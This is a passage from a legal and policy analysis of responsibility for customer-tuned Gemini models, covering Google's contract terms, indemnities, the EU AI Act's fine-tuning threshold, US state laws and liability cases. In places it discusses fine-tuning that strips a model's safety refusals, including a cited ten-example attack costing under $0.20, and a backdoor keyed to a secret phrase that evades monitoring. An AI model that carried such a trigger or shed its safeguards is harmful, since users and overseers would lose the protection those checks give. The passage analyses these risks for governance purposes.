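In any case, reading the data would not settle the matter, because harmless examples can weaken refusals too.

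**Testing the adapter.** This premise is much stronger, because the service terms forbid Google to use the bank's model, and sending it Google's own harmful test requests would be using it. Google could point to its right to monitor its services, but that is a weak basis for running a customer's model for Google's own purposes. It could also rely on the unclear definition of an adapter, though few customers would find that convincing.

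The ban probably allows Google access if the customer authorises it. The terms say that neither "Google nor any third party not authorized by Customer" may have access. Read strictly, "not authorized by Customer" might apply only to third parties. But the ban is meant to protect the customer, so it would be strange if the bank couldn't ask Google to test its model. Google already runs an automatic evaluation after tuning when a customer requests one.

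The last premise is at least partly false, because Google can learn something from the bank's ordinary traffic without reading the tuning data or sending any test requests. Its non-configurable filters already check both prompts and answers, so examining an answer automatically wouldn't be new. Google could count how often the model answers suspicious requests and store only the total, which would keep its promise not to store answers.

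Suppose Google's classifiers flag 200 requests to the bank's assistant in a week, and the base model would normally answer 2% of requests like these. The expected number of answers is 4. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation is:

√(200 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 2

If the tuned model answers 30 of them, chance is very unlikely to be the explanation. These figures are invented. The bank's users might ask more innocent questions that sound suspicious, so a high count would be a reason to investigate, not proof that the safeguards had failed. This method also works only after launch, when some harmful answers may already have reached users.

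Together, the terms bar Google from secretly testing a customer's model. They still allow Google to learn about the model's safety in other ways and to ask the customer for permission to test it.

### Checking a model without reading its data

The simplest solution would be for Google to automatically compare the base and tuned models' refusals after every tuning job and give the bank the result. No employee would need to see the tuning data.

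Google would have to write the test requests itself, which would also simplify the contract. The service terms define a "Generated Output" as something Gemini produces from customer data. Answers to Google's own test requests don't clearly fit that definition, so the limit on storing Generated Output might not apply. Google should still keep only the scores, because a model that has memorised a bank customer's account details could repeat them in a test answer.

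A probe like the one Cao and colleagues used would reveal even less, because it works without the model's answers. But running the probe on Google's test requests would still use the bank's model, so Google would need the bank's permission. Running it on requests the bank's users were already sending would be easier to justify as monitoring.

Google Cloud already asks customers for permission to store and review their prompts and answers through the Advanced AI Safety Addendum. Permission for an automatic test would be far less intrusive. Google could add this permission to the terms that customers accept before tuning and limit the test to a published list of topics.

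Some customers might object to a standard test. A security firm, for example, may have good reasons to tune Gemini to answer alarming questions, and the test could make its model look unsafe. Google could respond to a poor score by asking for an explanation instead of blocking the model automatically. It could also require the test only for base models that have reached one of the Framework's capability levels, where weakened refusals matter most.

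Google could instead ask customers to do the testing and report their scores. This would keep tuned models completely isolated, but a company might skip the test or invent the results. An independent tester would be more credible, but Google's terms allow customers to run benchmark tests of its services only themselves, not through a third party. If a safety test counts as a benchmark, the bank might need Google's consent before hiring an outside laboratory.

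The terms also make it hard to publish the results. A customer must release all the information others need to replicate a benchmark, and for a tuned model this could include confidential training data. Google could solve both problems by making an exception for safety tests.

Confidential computing might eventually let an independent tester score a tuned model without seeing the adapter or showing the bank the test questions. The tester's software would run the requests inside protected hardware and release only the score. Google doesn't offer this for tuned Gemini models, and it would add cost and complexity that probably aren't worthwhile for most support assistants.

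None of these checks would reliably catch a customer who trained a model to comply with harmful requests only when the requests contained a secret phrase. An automatic test would be much better at finding accidental damage. An honest bank would want to know about such damage before its customers did.

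## How Google's contracts divide responsibility

Cloud companies and their customers usually split the work of security, an arrangement called shared responsibility. The provider protects the data centres, machines and software it runs, while the customer protects its own data and controls its settings and employees' access. The split depends on the service. A company that rents a virtual machine has to update the operating system itself, but a company that uses Gemini through Vertex AI has no operating system to maintain.

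Google calls its approach to dividing responsibility "shared fate". It argues that a customer's security failure hurts Google too, so Google should help prevent it instead of only explaining whose fault it was. Google offers secure default settings, tested designs that customers can copy, and help getting cyber insurance. Content filters that are off by default fit this approach poorly. Shared fate doesn't make Google liable for anything it hasn't promised in the contract. For generative AI, its main such promise is to cover some intellectual property claims, such as copyright claims.

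### Who answers for a tuned model

Google's standard contracts have no clause about how a tuned model behaves, but several clauses together make the customer responsible for that behavior. Google Cloud's Service Specific Terms of 16 July 2026 make the customer responsible for all customer data, including Gemini's answers, unless the contract or the law provides otherwise. A bank, for example, is therefore responsible for what its tuned assistant tells people, even though Google runs the model.

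The bank could reasonably argue that this clause is about the files customers upload, since the only duties it spells out concern rights to use data. But another clause makes the customer "solely responsible" for using, not using or modifying the safety filters, and for disregarding Google's safety instructions. The words "not using" cover a bank that never opened the settings page.

| Part of the service | Google's share | Customer's share |
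|---|---|---|
| Data centres, machines and platform software | Runs and secures them | None |
| Base model | Trains and tests it | Decides whether it suits the task |
| Account, passwords and API keys | Provides access controls | Keeps them safe and answers for any use of the account |
| Tuning data | Stores it and keeps it apart from other customers' data | Chooses it and secures the rights to it |
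| Content filters | Builds them | Answers for changing them or leaving them off |
| Tuned model's answers | Runs the model | Answers for what it says |
| Agents' actions | Provides the tools | Authorises, supervises and answers for the actions |

### The Terms of Service

A business that signs up online accepts the Google Cloud Terms of Service. A negotiated contract, such as a Master Agreement, replaces them, so a large company may have obtained better terms than a small one. Google can change the online terms, and material changes generally take effect 30 days after Google posts them. A customer who keeps using the service accepts the changes.

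Under the 13 October 2025 version of the contract (Google Cloud, 2025), the customer must ensure that its own use and its users' use comply with the contract. It must make reasonable efforts to stop unauthorised use and must report any it discovers. It is also responsible for any use of its account, which seems to include use by someone with a stolen key.

Google may review a customer's applications, data and projects to investigate a potential breach of its Acceptable Use Policy. Because this right covers more than prompts, it gives Google a clearer basis for examining a suspicious tuning file than abuse monitoring does. However, the right applies only when there is a potential breach, and a bank that accidentally weakens Gemini's refusals by tuning on polite conversations hasn't given Google any reason to suspect one.

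Three clauses explain what Google can do about misuse:

- **Section 4.1:** If a customer or one of its users breaks the Acceptable Use Policy, Google asks the customer to correct the problem. Google may suspend the service if the customer fails to do so within 24 hours.
- **Section 4.2:** Google may suspend a customer immediately in some cases, such as to protect other customers, comply with the law or respond to suspected unauthorised access. A breach of the Service Specific Terms is also sufficient.
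- **Section 4.3:** This is the contractual basis for abuse monitoring, including the logging of flagged prompts.

Section 4.3 permits this monitoring but doesn't require Google to find every abuser. A travel company would therefore struggle to blame Google for not noticing that someone was using the company's assistant to write malware. In July 2026, Google Cloud clarified that it may also log prompts flagged for potential abuse from resellers' customers who aren't on the online terms.

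Google has strengthened its position twice since then. ConductAtlas (2026) reports that from 2 September Google could end a contract immediately if it reasonably decided that a customer's serious breach could not be fixed. Previously, customers always had 30 days to fix such a breach. Customers didn't gain the same right against Google. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* reports that a revision dated 12 October extended the restrictions on use to AI agents and made customers responsible for defending Google against claims arising from breaches involving agents.

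### Restrictions on what customers may build

Under the Service Specific Terms, customers may not use generative AI in a service aimed at people under 18 or likely to attract them. They also may not use it for clinical purposes or as a substitute for professional medical advice, though they may use it for scheduling and other administrative work.

A game studio can therefore loosen a filter to get more violent dialogue, but it can't put Gemini in a game that teenagers are likely to play. Google may suspend the studio immediately if it suspects the studio has broken this age rule. Similarly, a clinic can follow Google's technical guides exactly when tuning Gemini to discuss symptoms more freely, and still break the contract by using the tuned model to advise patients.

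The Acceptable Use Policy covers Google Cloud services in general. The current version, which is undated, bans illegal activity, fraud, malware, spam and the promotion of violence. It also forbids customers to "alter, disable, interfere with or circumvent" any aspect of the services. Switching off a content filter presumably doesn't break this rule, because Google provides the switch and the service terms allow for customers who don't use filters. Deliberately tuning Gemini on examples of it complying with harmful requests is much closer to circumvention.

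The policy also bans testing the services to find limitations or vulnerabilities unless the contract expressly permits it. This could cover a bank's tests of its tuned model's refusals. The bank can cite its right to run benchmark tests, and Google is unlikely to punish a customer for checking its own assistant. Still, Google could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that expressly permits safety tests of tuned models.

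The Acceptable Use Policy also includes Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which applies to Google's generative AI more widely and which Google can update separately. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, it prohibits getting around Google's safety systems and requires human oversight of high-stakes automated decisions in areas such as employment. An employer that let a tuned model reject job applicants without human oversight would break this rule, however accurate the model was. Google alone decides whether to make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic work.

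### What the indemnity covers

An indemnity is a promise to defend someone against a legal claim and cover the resulting liability. Google offers two such promises for generative AI. The first covers claims that Google infringed intellectual property by training its models on someone's work. The second covers claims that a model's answer infringes someone's intellectual property. Google Cloud describes the second as protection for companies that follow responsible AI practices.

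Suppose a publisher sues a retailer because the retailer's assistant reproduced several pages of a repair manual. Google would generally defend the retailer if the answer was unmodified and came from a paid service on Google's list of indemnified services. The list of 22 April includes Gemini, but only generally available versions used through the platform (Google Cloud, 2026). Other companies' models on Vertex AI, such as Claude, have separate terms, and Google's indemnity doesn't cover them.

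Google's cover still applies after tuning, because it expressly includes modified Google models and customers' adapters used with a Google model. But the customer must have the necessary rights to its tuning data, which may be complicated for support transcripts. An outside call centre may have written half of each conversation, and an employee may have pasted in passages from another company's manual. The retailer should check its rights before it starts the tuning job, because Google can refuse to cover an infringing answer if those rights are missing.

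Google also excludes answers that the customer knew or should have known were likely to infringe, and answers that the customer used after the rights holder complained. It excludes some trademark claims as well.

### Whether switched-off filters cancel it

The indemnity doesn't apply if the customer "disregards, disables, modifies, or circumvents" filters, source citations, instructions or other tools that Google provides for responsible use. A retailer that turned on the dangerous-content filter and later switched it off has plainly disabled a filter.

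The position is less clear for a retailer that left the filters at their default setting, which is off. The retailer didn't disable anything, but Google could argue that it disregarded the filters, especially since Google recommends them for public-facing applications. The retailer could answer that Google can't reasonably advertise legal protection and then withdraw it from everyone who accepts Google's own settings. The retailer has the better argument, but a company relying on the indemnity would be wise to get written confirmation that it applies.

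A filter for sexual content doesn't affect whether an answer copies a repair manual, but Google doesn't limit the exclusion to filters that could have prevented the infringement. A court might read such a limit into the clause. Ignoring a source citation would be a much better reason to refuse cover, since citations help customers notice copied text.

The indemnity for training data has no comparable exclusion. If an author sued the retailer over the books Google used to train Gemini, the retailer's filter settings wouldn't affect the indemnity.

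Preview features leave a bigger gap, because Google gives no indemnity for them and limits its liability to $25,000 or the contract's ordinary limit, whichever is lower, with exceptions such as death or injury caused by negligence. Reinforcement tuning of Gemini 3 models is still in preview, so customers who use it shouldn't count on copyright indemnity for the tuned model's answers. Under Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, customers may normally use previews only for evaluation and testing, and may not show the output to outsiders. Google lifts those restrictions for certain models on Vertex AI, including Gemini 3 Flash, but a company should confirm that the restrictions don't apply to its tuning method before launching a public chatbot.

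| Claim against the customer | Does Google cover it? | Effect of tuning | Effect of leaving filters off |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer copies protected work | Yes, with exclusions | Cover continues if the customer has the rights to its tuning data | Disabling a filter can remove cover; the effect of an off-by-default filter is unclear |
| Google trained Gemini on protected work | Yes | No specific exclusion | No specific exclusion |
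| An answer causes injury or financial loss | No | None | None: there is no cover to lose |

The last row matters most for safety. If a bank's assistant misstates a fee and a customer loses money, the indemnity doesn't protect the bank, because the customer's claim isn't about intellectual property. This is true even if the bank tuned the model perfectly and turned on every filter.

### A chatbot that gives dangerous advice

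Suppose an appliance retailer tunes Gemini 3.8 Flash on 500 support transcripts, leaves the filters off and puts the assistant on its website. A user asks how to get rid of a smell in a washing machine. The assistant recommends combining bleach and vinegar, which releases toxic chlorine gas, and the user ends up in hospital.

The cause may be hard to establish. The tuned model might have combined advice from two transcripts, one recommending bleach and the other vinegar, but the base model might have made the same mistake. If the dangerous-content filter had been on, it might have blocked the answer, or it might have rated it as ordinary cleaning advice. Because the filter was off, Vertex AI returned no scores that would help settle the question.

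If the user sues the retailer, Google doesn't have to defend the retailer. The retailer could try to recover its losses from Google by arguing that the model or the tuning service was defective. But Google warned in its service terms that Gemini may give inaccurate answers, and made the retailer solely responsible for not using the filters. According to ConductAtlas, Google also disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows. Even if the retailer won, it might recover very little if its bill was small, because the contract's general limit on liability is tied to the fees paid.

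If the user sues Google instead, the retailer may have to pay for Google's defence. ConductAtlas reports that customers must defend and indemnify Google against claims arising from their data or their applications. The assistant is the retailer's application, and its answers count as the retailer's data, so Google would have a strong case. The retailer could reply that the claim arose from Google's model. That argument would be more convincing if tests showed that the untuned model gave the same advice. Google would recover little if the retailer were bankrupt.

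The user isn't a party to any of these contracts and has no agreement with Google, though they may have accepted the retailer's website terms. They therefore can't demand that Google keep its promises to the retailer, and Google generally can't use the retailer's contract to limit what it owes them. The user's rights against both companies depend on the law, and the contracts mainly decide which company bears the cost afterwards.

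If the user had instead asked the assistant to help make a poison to kill someone, the request would have broken Google's use policies, and Google could have required the retailer to fix the problem within 24 hours or lose access. If the assistant had been an agent that ordered the wrong part and charged the user $900, the retailer would have been solely responsible for that too. Google states that an agent's actions aren't Generated Output, so the indemnity for output wouldn't cover them even in an intellectual property dispute.

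### Who should carry the risk

There is a good case for Google's approach. The retailer chose the transcripts, wrote the instructions and opened the assistant to the public. It knows that its customers ask about bleach, and it can test those questions or send them to a person. Google serves a huge number of businesses and, for most Gemini models, doesn't log the answers, so it can't know that one retailer's cleaning advice is wrong. If Google had to pay for every such mistake, it would probably charge more or stop selling tuning to small companies. Lawyers and economists often argue that a risk should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and for bad cleaning advice that is usually the retailer.

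But Google is in a much better position to prevent other failures. The retailer can't inspect Gemini's weights, repair its safety training or change how the tuning service works. Only Google can test the base model from the inside and see how ordinary tuning affects refusals across many customers. Google also chose to leave the filters off by default and to offer tuning metrics that don't measure safety. If tuning on 500 harmless transcripts makes Gemini more likely to explain how to build a weapon, the contracts still make the retailer responsible for the answer, even though it has done nothing obviously careless.

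Google already carries the risk that Gemini's training infringed someone's copyright, because customers can't see what Gemini was trained on. Customers also can't see what tuning does to Gemini's safety training, so similar reasoning applies. The comparison is imperfect because the harm from a weakened refusal depends far more on who uses the assistant and for what. An unlimited promise to pay for injuries would also reward customers who did no testing.

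A narrower promise would be fairer. If Google published refusal rates before and after ordinary tuning, it could accept some liability when a customer's results were much worse. To qualify, the customer would have to use generally available features, follow the safety instructions and run a standard test before launch. The retailer would still be responsible for the bleach and vinegar mistake, which concerns its own products, while Google would be responsible for any defect in the tuning service that a careful retailer had no practical way to find.

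## Who is responsible in law for an altered model

Google and its customer can agree by contract which of them pays for a mistake, but they can't cancel a duty that a regulator enforces or take away an injured person's right to sue. In the European Union, the main law is the AI Act, which places most duties for a model on its provider. The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Google is the provider of Gemini, but a bank that tunes Gemini could in theory become the provider of the tuned version.

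The Act treats models and systems separately. Gemini is a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks. The bank's support assistant, which combines the model with a chat window and instructions, is an AI system. The bank is normally that system's provider, even if it never tunes the model. For an ordinary assistant, the bank's main duty is to make sure people know they are talking to AI. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that this duty applies to systems that companies put on the market after 2 August 2026.

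### When tuning makes a customer the provider

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 basic calculations. Google doesn't publish the number for Gemini, but its strongest models almost certainly exceed the threshold.

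The Act doesn't specify how much a customer must change a model to become its provider. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), the European Commission considers a customer the provider only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model as an indication of such a change.

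Customers often can't know or estimate the original figure. In that case, the Commission instead uses a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

A customer that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the altered model does too, and the customer must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

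### A worked example

The Commission gives a formula for estimating the computing power used to train some large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, setting P to the number of active parameters gives a better estimate.

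Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has 100 billion active parameters and a customer tunes it on 100 million tokens, counting repeated passes through the data:

6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19 operations

A third of 10^25 is about 3.3 × 10^24, or about 55,000 times the compute used by the job. Even if the model were ten times as large, the job would fall short by a factor of more than 5,000.

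| Training tokens, counting repeats | Operations | Distance from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million (500 examples of 1,000 tokens, three passes) | 9 × 10^17 | About 3.7 million times below |
| 100 million | 6 × 10^19 | About 55,000 times below |
| 5.6 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | At the threshold |

Training an adapter takes somewhat less computing than the formula gives, because the base weights stay frozen. Reinforcement tuning may take much more, because the model writes many answers during training. But a job that took 1,000 times as much computing as the 100-million-token example would still use only about 1/55 of the threshold.

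The Commission doesn't say whether it adds up a customer's successive fine-tuning jobs, so the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep a running total. Even if the jobs are added up, a Gemini customer is unlikely to reach the threshold, because that would take 150 years of running the 100-million-token job every day.

### What this leaves with Google

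The bank doesn't become the provider, but the Commission doesn't expressly make Google responsible for the bank's changes. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even though it didn't make the changes.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, are sceptical of giving these duties to the original provider, because it often won't know what a customer has done. That objection is good for a model that anyone can download but much weaker for Gemini, because Google runs the tuning job, stores the adapter and serves the tuned model.

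The European Commission says in a footnote that deciding who modified a model may depend on who controls the weights, and it gives tuning through an API as an example. A Gemini customer never controls the weights, so a regulator could treat Google as the one that modified the model. The tuned version would then be part of Gemini's lifecycle, and Google must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout that lifecycle. Google could reply that the customer chose the data and ordered the tuning for its own purposes. The Commission leaves this to be decided case by case.

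Google would still have duties if the bank counted as the modifier. The Commission justifies shifting responsibility to the modifier above the one-third threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect systemic risk. This implies that Google should foresee the effects of smaller changes, particularly those it sells as a service. It needn't evaluate every bank's assistant, since the Commission asks for proportionate measures. But Google would find it hard to justify leaving tuning out of its risk assessment of a tunable Gemini model.

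Orrick warns that a customer who markets a modified model under its own name could become the provider even below the threshold. Hacker and Holweg would apply this to a company that gives its employees an assistant called "PromptCompany-GPT", though they think an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" would avoid the problem. Their reading seems too broad for an internal tool, because the European Commission says an employer who gives staff licences for a model already on the EU market isn't its provider. A company that sold access to its tuned Gemini as its own model would take a bigger risk.

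Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, which should include Gemini 2.5. The Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same main training run as one model, so a release with a new name could still qualify for the later deadline. Outsiders may be unable to tell which Gemini releases share a training run.

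### Small changes that remove safeguards

The amount of computing used to tune a model is a poor measure of how the tuning affects its refusals. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the most dangerous changes, those that remove safeguards, take so little computing that they fall below any threshold for a significant modification. He cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's tuning service to compromise a model's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

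Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because a threshold low enough to cover fine-tuning on ten harmful examples would also cover every retailer that tunes a model to match its own tone.

Distillation raises a related problem because the Commission's count of the computing behind a student model includes generating private training data but not training the teacher. A student could therefore gain much of a powerful model's ability with a small fraction of the counted computing. Hacker and Holweg argue that the law should presume such a student has the teacher's capabilities unless there is evidence against it.

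They still consider computing power a workable first test, and would combine it with "consequence scanning", which looks for risks that a change has introduced or made worse. This would catch a company that turned a capable model into a source of hate speech, but it would require far more judgment than calculating computing power.

The Commission can fairly say that its threshold is only an indication. Its underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, and removing the refusals of a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent could meet that test however little computing it took. But the Commission's *General FAQ* makes the threshold sound decisive by saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computing power. A business that relied on the FAQ could reasonably feel misled if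 a regulator later applied the broader test. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

This weakness matters less for Gemini because Google has continuing duties. It still means that a customer who deliberately removes Gemini's refusals probably takes on no safety duties for the model under the Act, though the customer may be breaking its contract or other laws.

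### What the Code of Practice adds

Google has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk, and three of the chapter's commitments matter most for tuning.

The first commitment is that a provider's safeguards must be robust enough under adversarial pressure. The chapter gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks as examples. How robust the safeguards must be depends partly on how the provider releases the model. Google sells tuning to businesses, so it can hardly treat such attacks as unlikely. The commitment doesn't require safeguards that no tuning can remove, and Google could rely partly on filters and monitoring outside the model.

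Google must also update its safety report to the Commission if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Such grounds include further training that materially changes the model and a material change in how others use it. This duty is broader than the reassessment test in Google's own Framework, which depends on a gain in ability. If Google learned that ordinary tuning badly weakened Gemini's refusals, it would probably have to revise its report even though the model was no more capable.

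Finally, Google has to monitor its models after release. The chapter suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, and analysing prompts and answers in ways that protect privacy. It doesn't clearly require a provider to monitor each customer's tuned version separately, but Google would learn little about the effects of tuning if it monitored only the base model.

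Signing the Code has practical advantages. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may take them into account when it sets a fine. Providers that haven't signed can expect more requests for information, including about modifications to their models.

### High-risk systems

A separate part of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, including many that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under these rules, a customer can take on heavy duties without using much computing power. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

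A bank that builds a credit-scoring system on Gemini is the system's provider from the start, whether or not it tunes the model. Other companies can become providers later under Article 25 of the Act. For example, if a software firm sells a recruitment system built on Gemini, an employer could take over the firm's duties by putting its own name on the system or by substantially modifying it. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose.

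Tuning the recruitment system on the employer's past hiring decisions could therefore be a substantial modification, even with only 500 examples. Switching off a filter could also be one if the original assessment relied on that filter.

A change of purpose can have the same effect without any technical change. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to assess a few job candidates. In their view, the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results.

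The original provider must then give the new one information and reasonable technical access. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that a provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. But under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, according to Mayer Brown, a system advertised for broad use without excluding high-risk uses counts as high-risk from the start.

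Most of these rules don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cooley reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by other EU laws. A system in use before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that retunes an old recruitment system in 2028 could therefore bring it under the rules.

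### California and New York

California's SB 53 regulates companies that develop frontier models, which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this count includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for the first training run and 2 × 10^25 for later training, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would bring the model under the law.

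A bank that adds 6 × 10^19 operations to a model that has already passed 10^26 doesn't become a frontier developer. The law counts the modifications that a developer makes itself, and covers only those who have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold.

*California SB 53* (2025), a law reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which include Google, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. One such risk is that a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, excluding information already publicly available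 in a similar form.

Out of Control's commentary *More on SB 53* asks whose modifications trigger a new report. It considers the answer clear when the developer changes its own model, but not when someone else does. The bank owes no report. Google might owe one because it makes the tuned model available to the bank, but it would be strange for Google to publish a report on a private assistant that only one customer can call. The law doesn't define "substantially modified" but requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide, which leaves much of the decision to Google.

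Google's own additional training is more likely to trigger this law. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, for example, could be a substantially modified version of 3.8 Flash. But Google doesn't disclose how much computing power it used to train its Flash models, so the ones customers can tune may not be frontier models under the law.

California had earlier considered a separate threshold for tuning in SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one version of the bill would have covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to tune a covered model. The 100-million-token job would have fallen short of that threshold by a factor of 500,000.

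New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and, as later amended, is similar to California's SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Like SB 53, it is aimed at companies that build frontier models, and it is unlikely to cover a business that tunes one.

### Liability when someone is hurt

The AI Act's rules on providers don't determine who must compensate a victim. The Commission says its guidelines don't apply to liability law, so a customer whose fine-tuning is far below the one-third threshold could still be liable for harm.

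The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and manufacturers can be liable for defects even if they weren't careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and some loss of data. A person poisoned after following cleaning advice from a retailer's AI assistant might have a claim, but a bank customer who lost money because an assistant misstated a fee would have to rely on other law.

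Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that companies that substantially modify general-purpose models should count both as new manufacturers under the directive and as new providers under the AI Act. A single test would be easier to follow than two, but if courts borrowed the Commission's computing threshold, almost no one who tunes a model would qualify.

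"Control" matters especially for Gemini because it includes changes by others that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. Google offers tuning, runs the job and serves the result, so a court could easily find that the change stayed within Google's control. Google would then struggle to escape liability by blaming the modification. The retailer could also be liable, as the manufacturer of the assistant it built with Gemini as a component. If both are liable, the victim can seek full compensation from either.

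The law is less clear on whether bad advice makes software defective. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that printing harmful health advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. A retailer could argue that its assistant also just provides information. The victim could answer that a newspaper merely carries a columnist's words, whereas an assistant produces the advice itself, which is what it was made to do. The victim's argument seems better, but courts haven't settled the question.

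### Few decisions so far

No court or regulator appears to have published a decision on who is responsible for a customer's tuned version of Gemini, or on the Commission's one-third threshold. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and order a provider to withdraw one. But CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail. Early disagreements about tuning may therefore never become public.

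*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) gives some idea of how courts might divide responsibility. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misled about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A bank that blamed its tuned assistant would probably get a similar answer.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a chatbot app and Google after her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because the mother had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the allegation was true. The case didn't involve Vertex AI, but a company that helps adapt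 a model for a customer's product could be sued as well as the customer.
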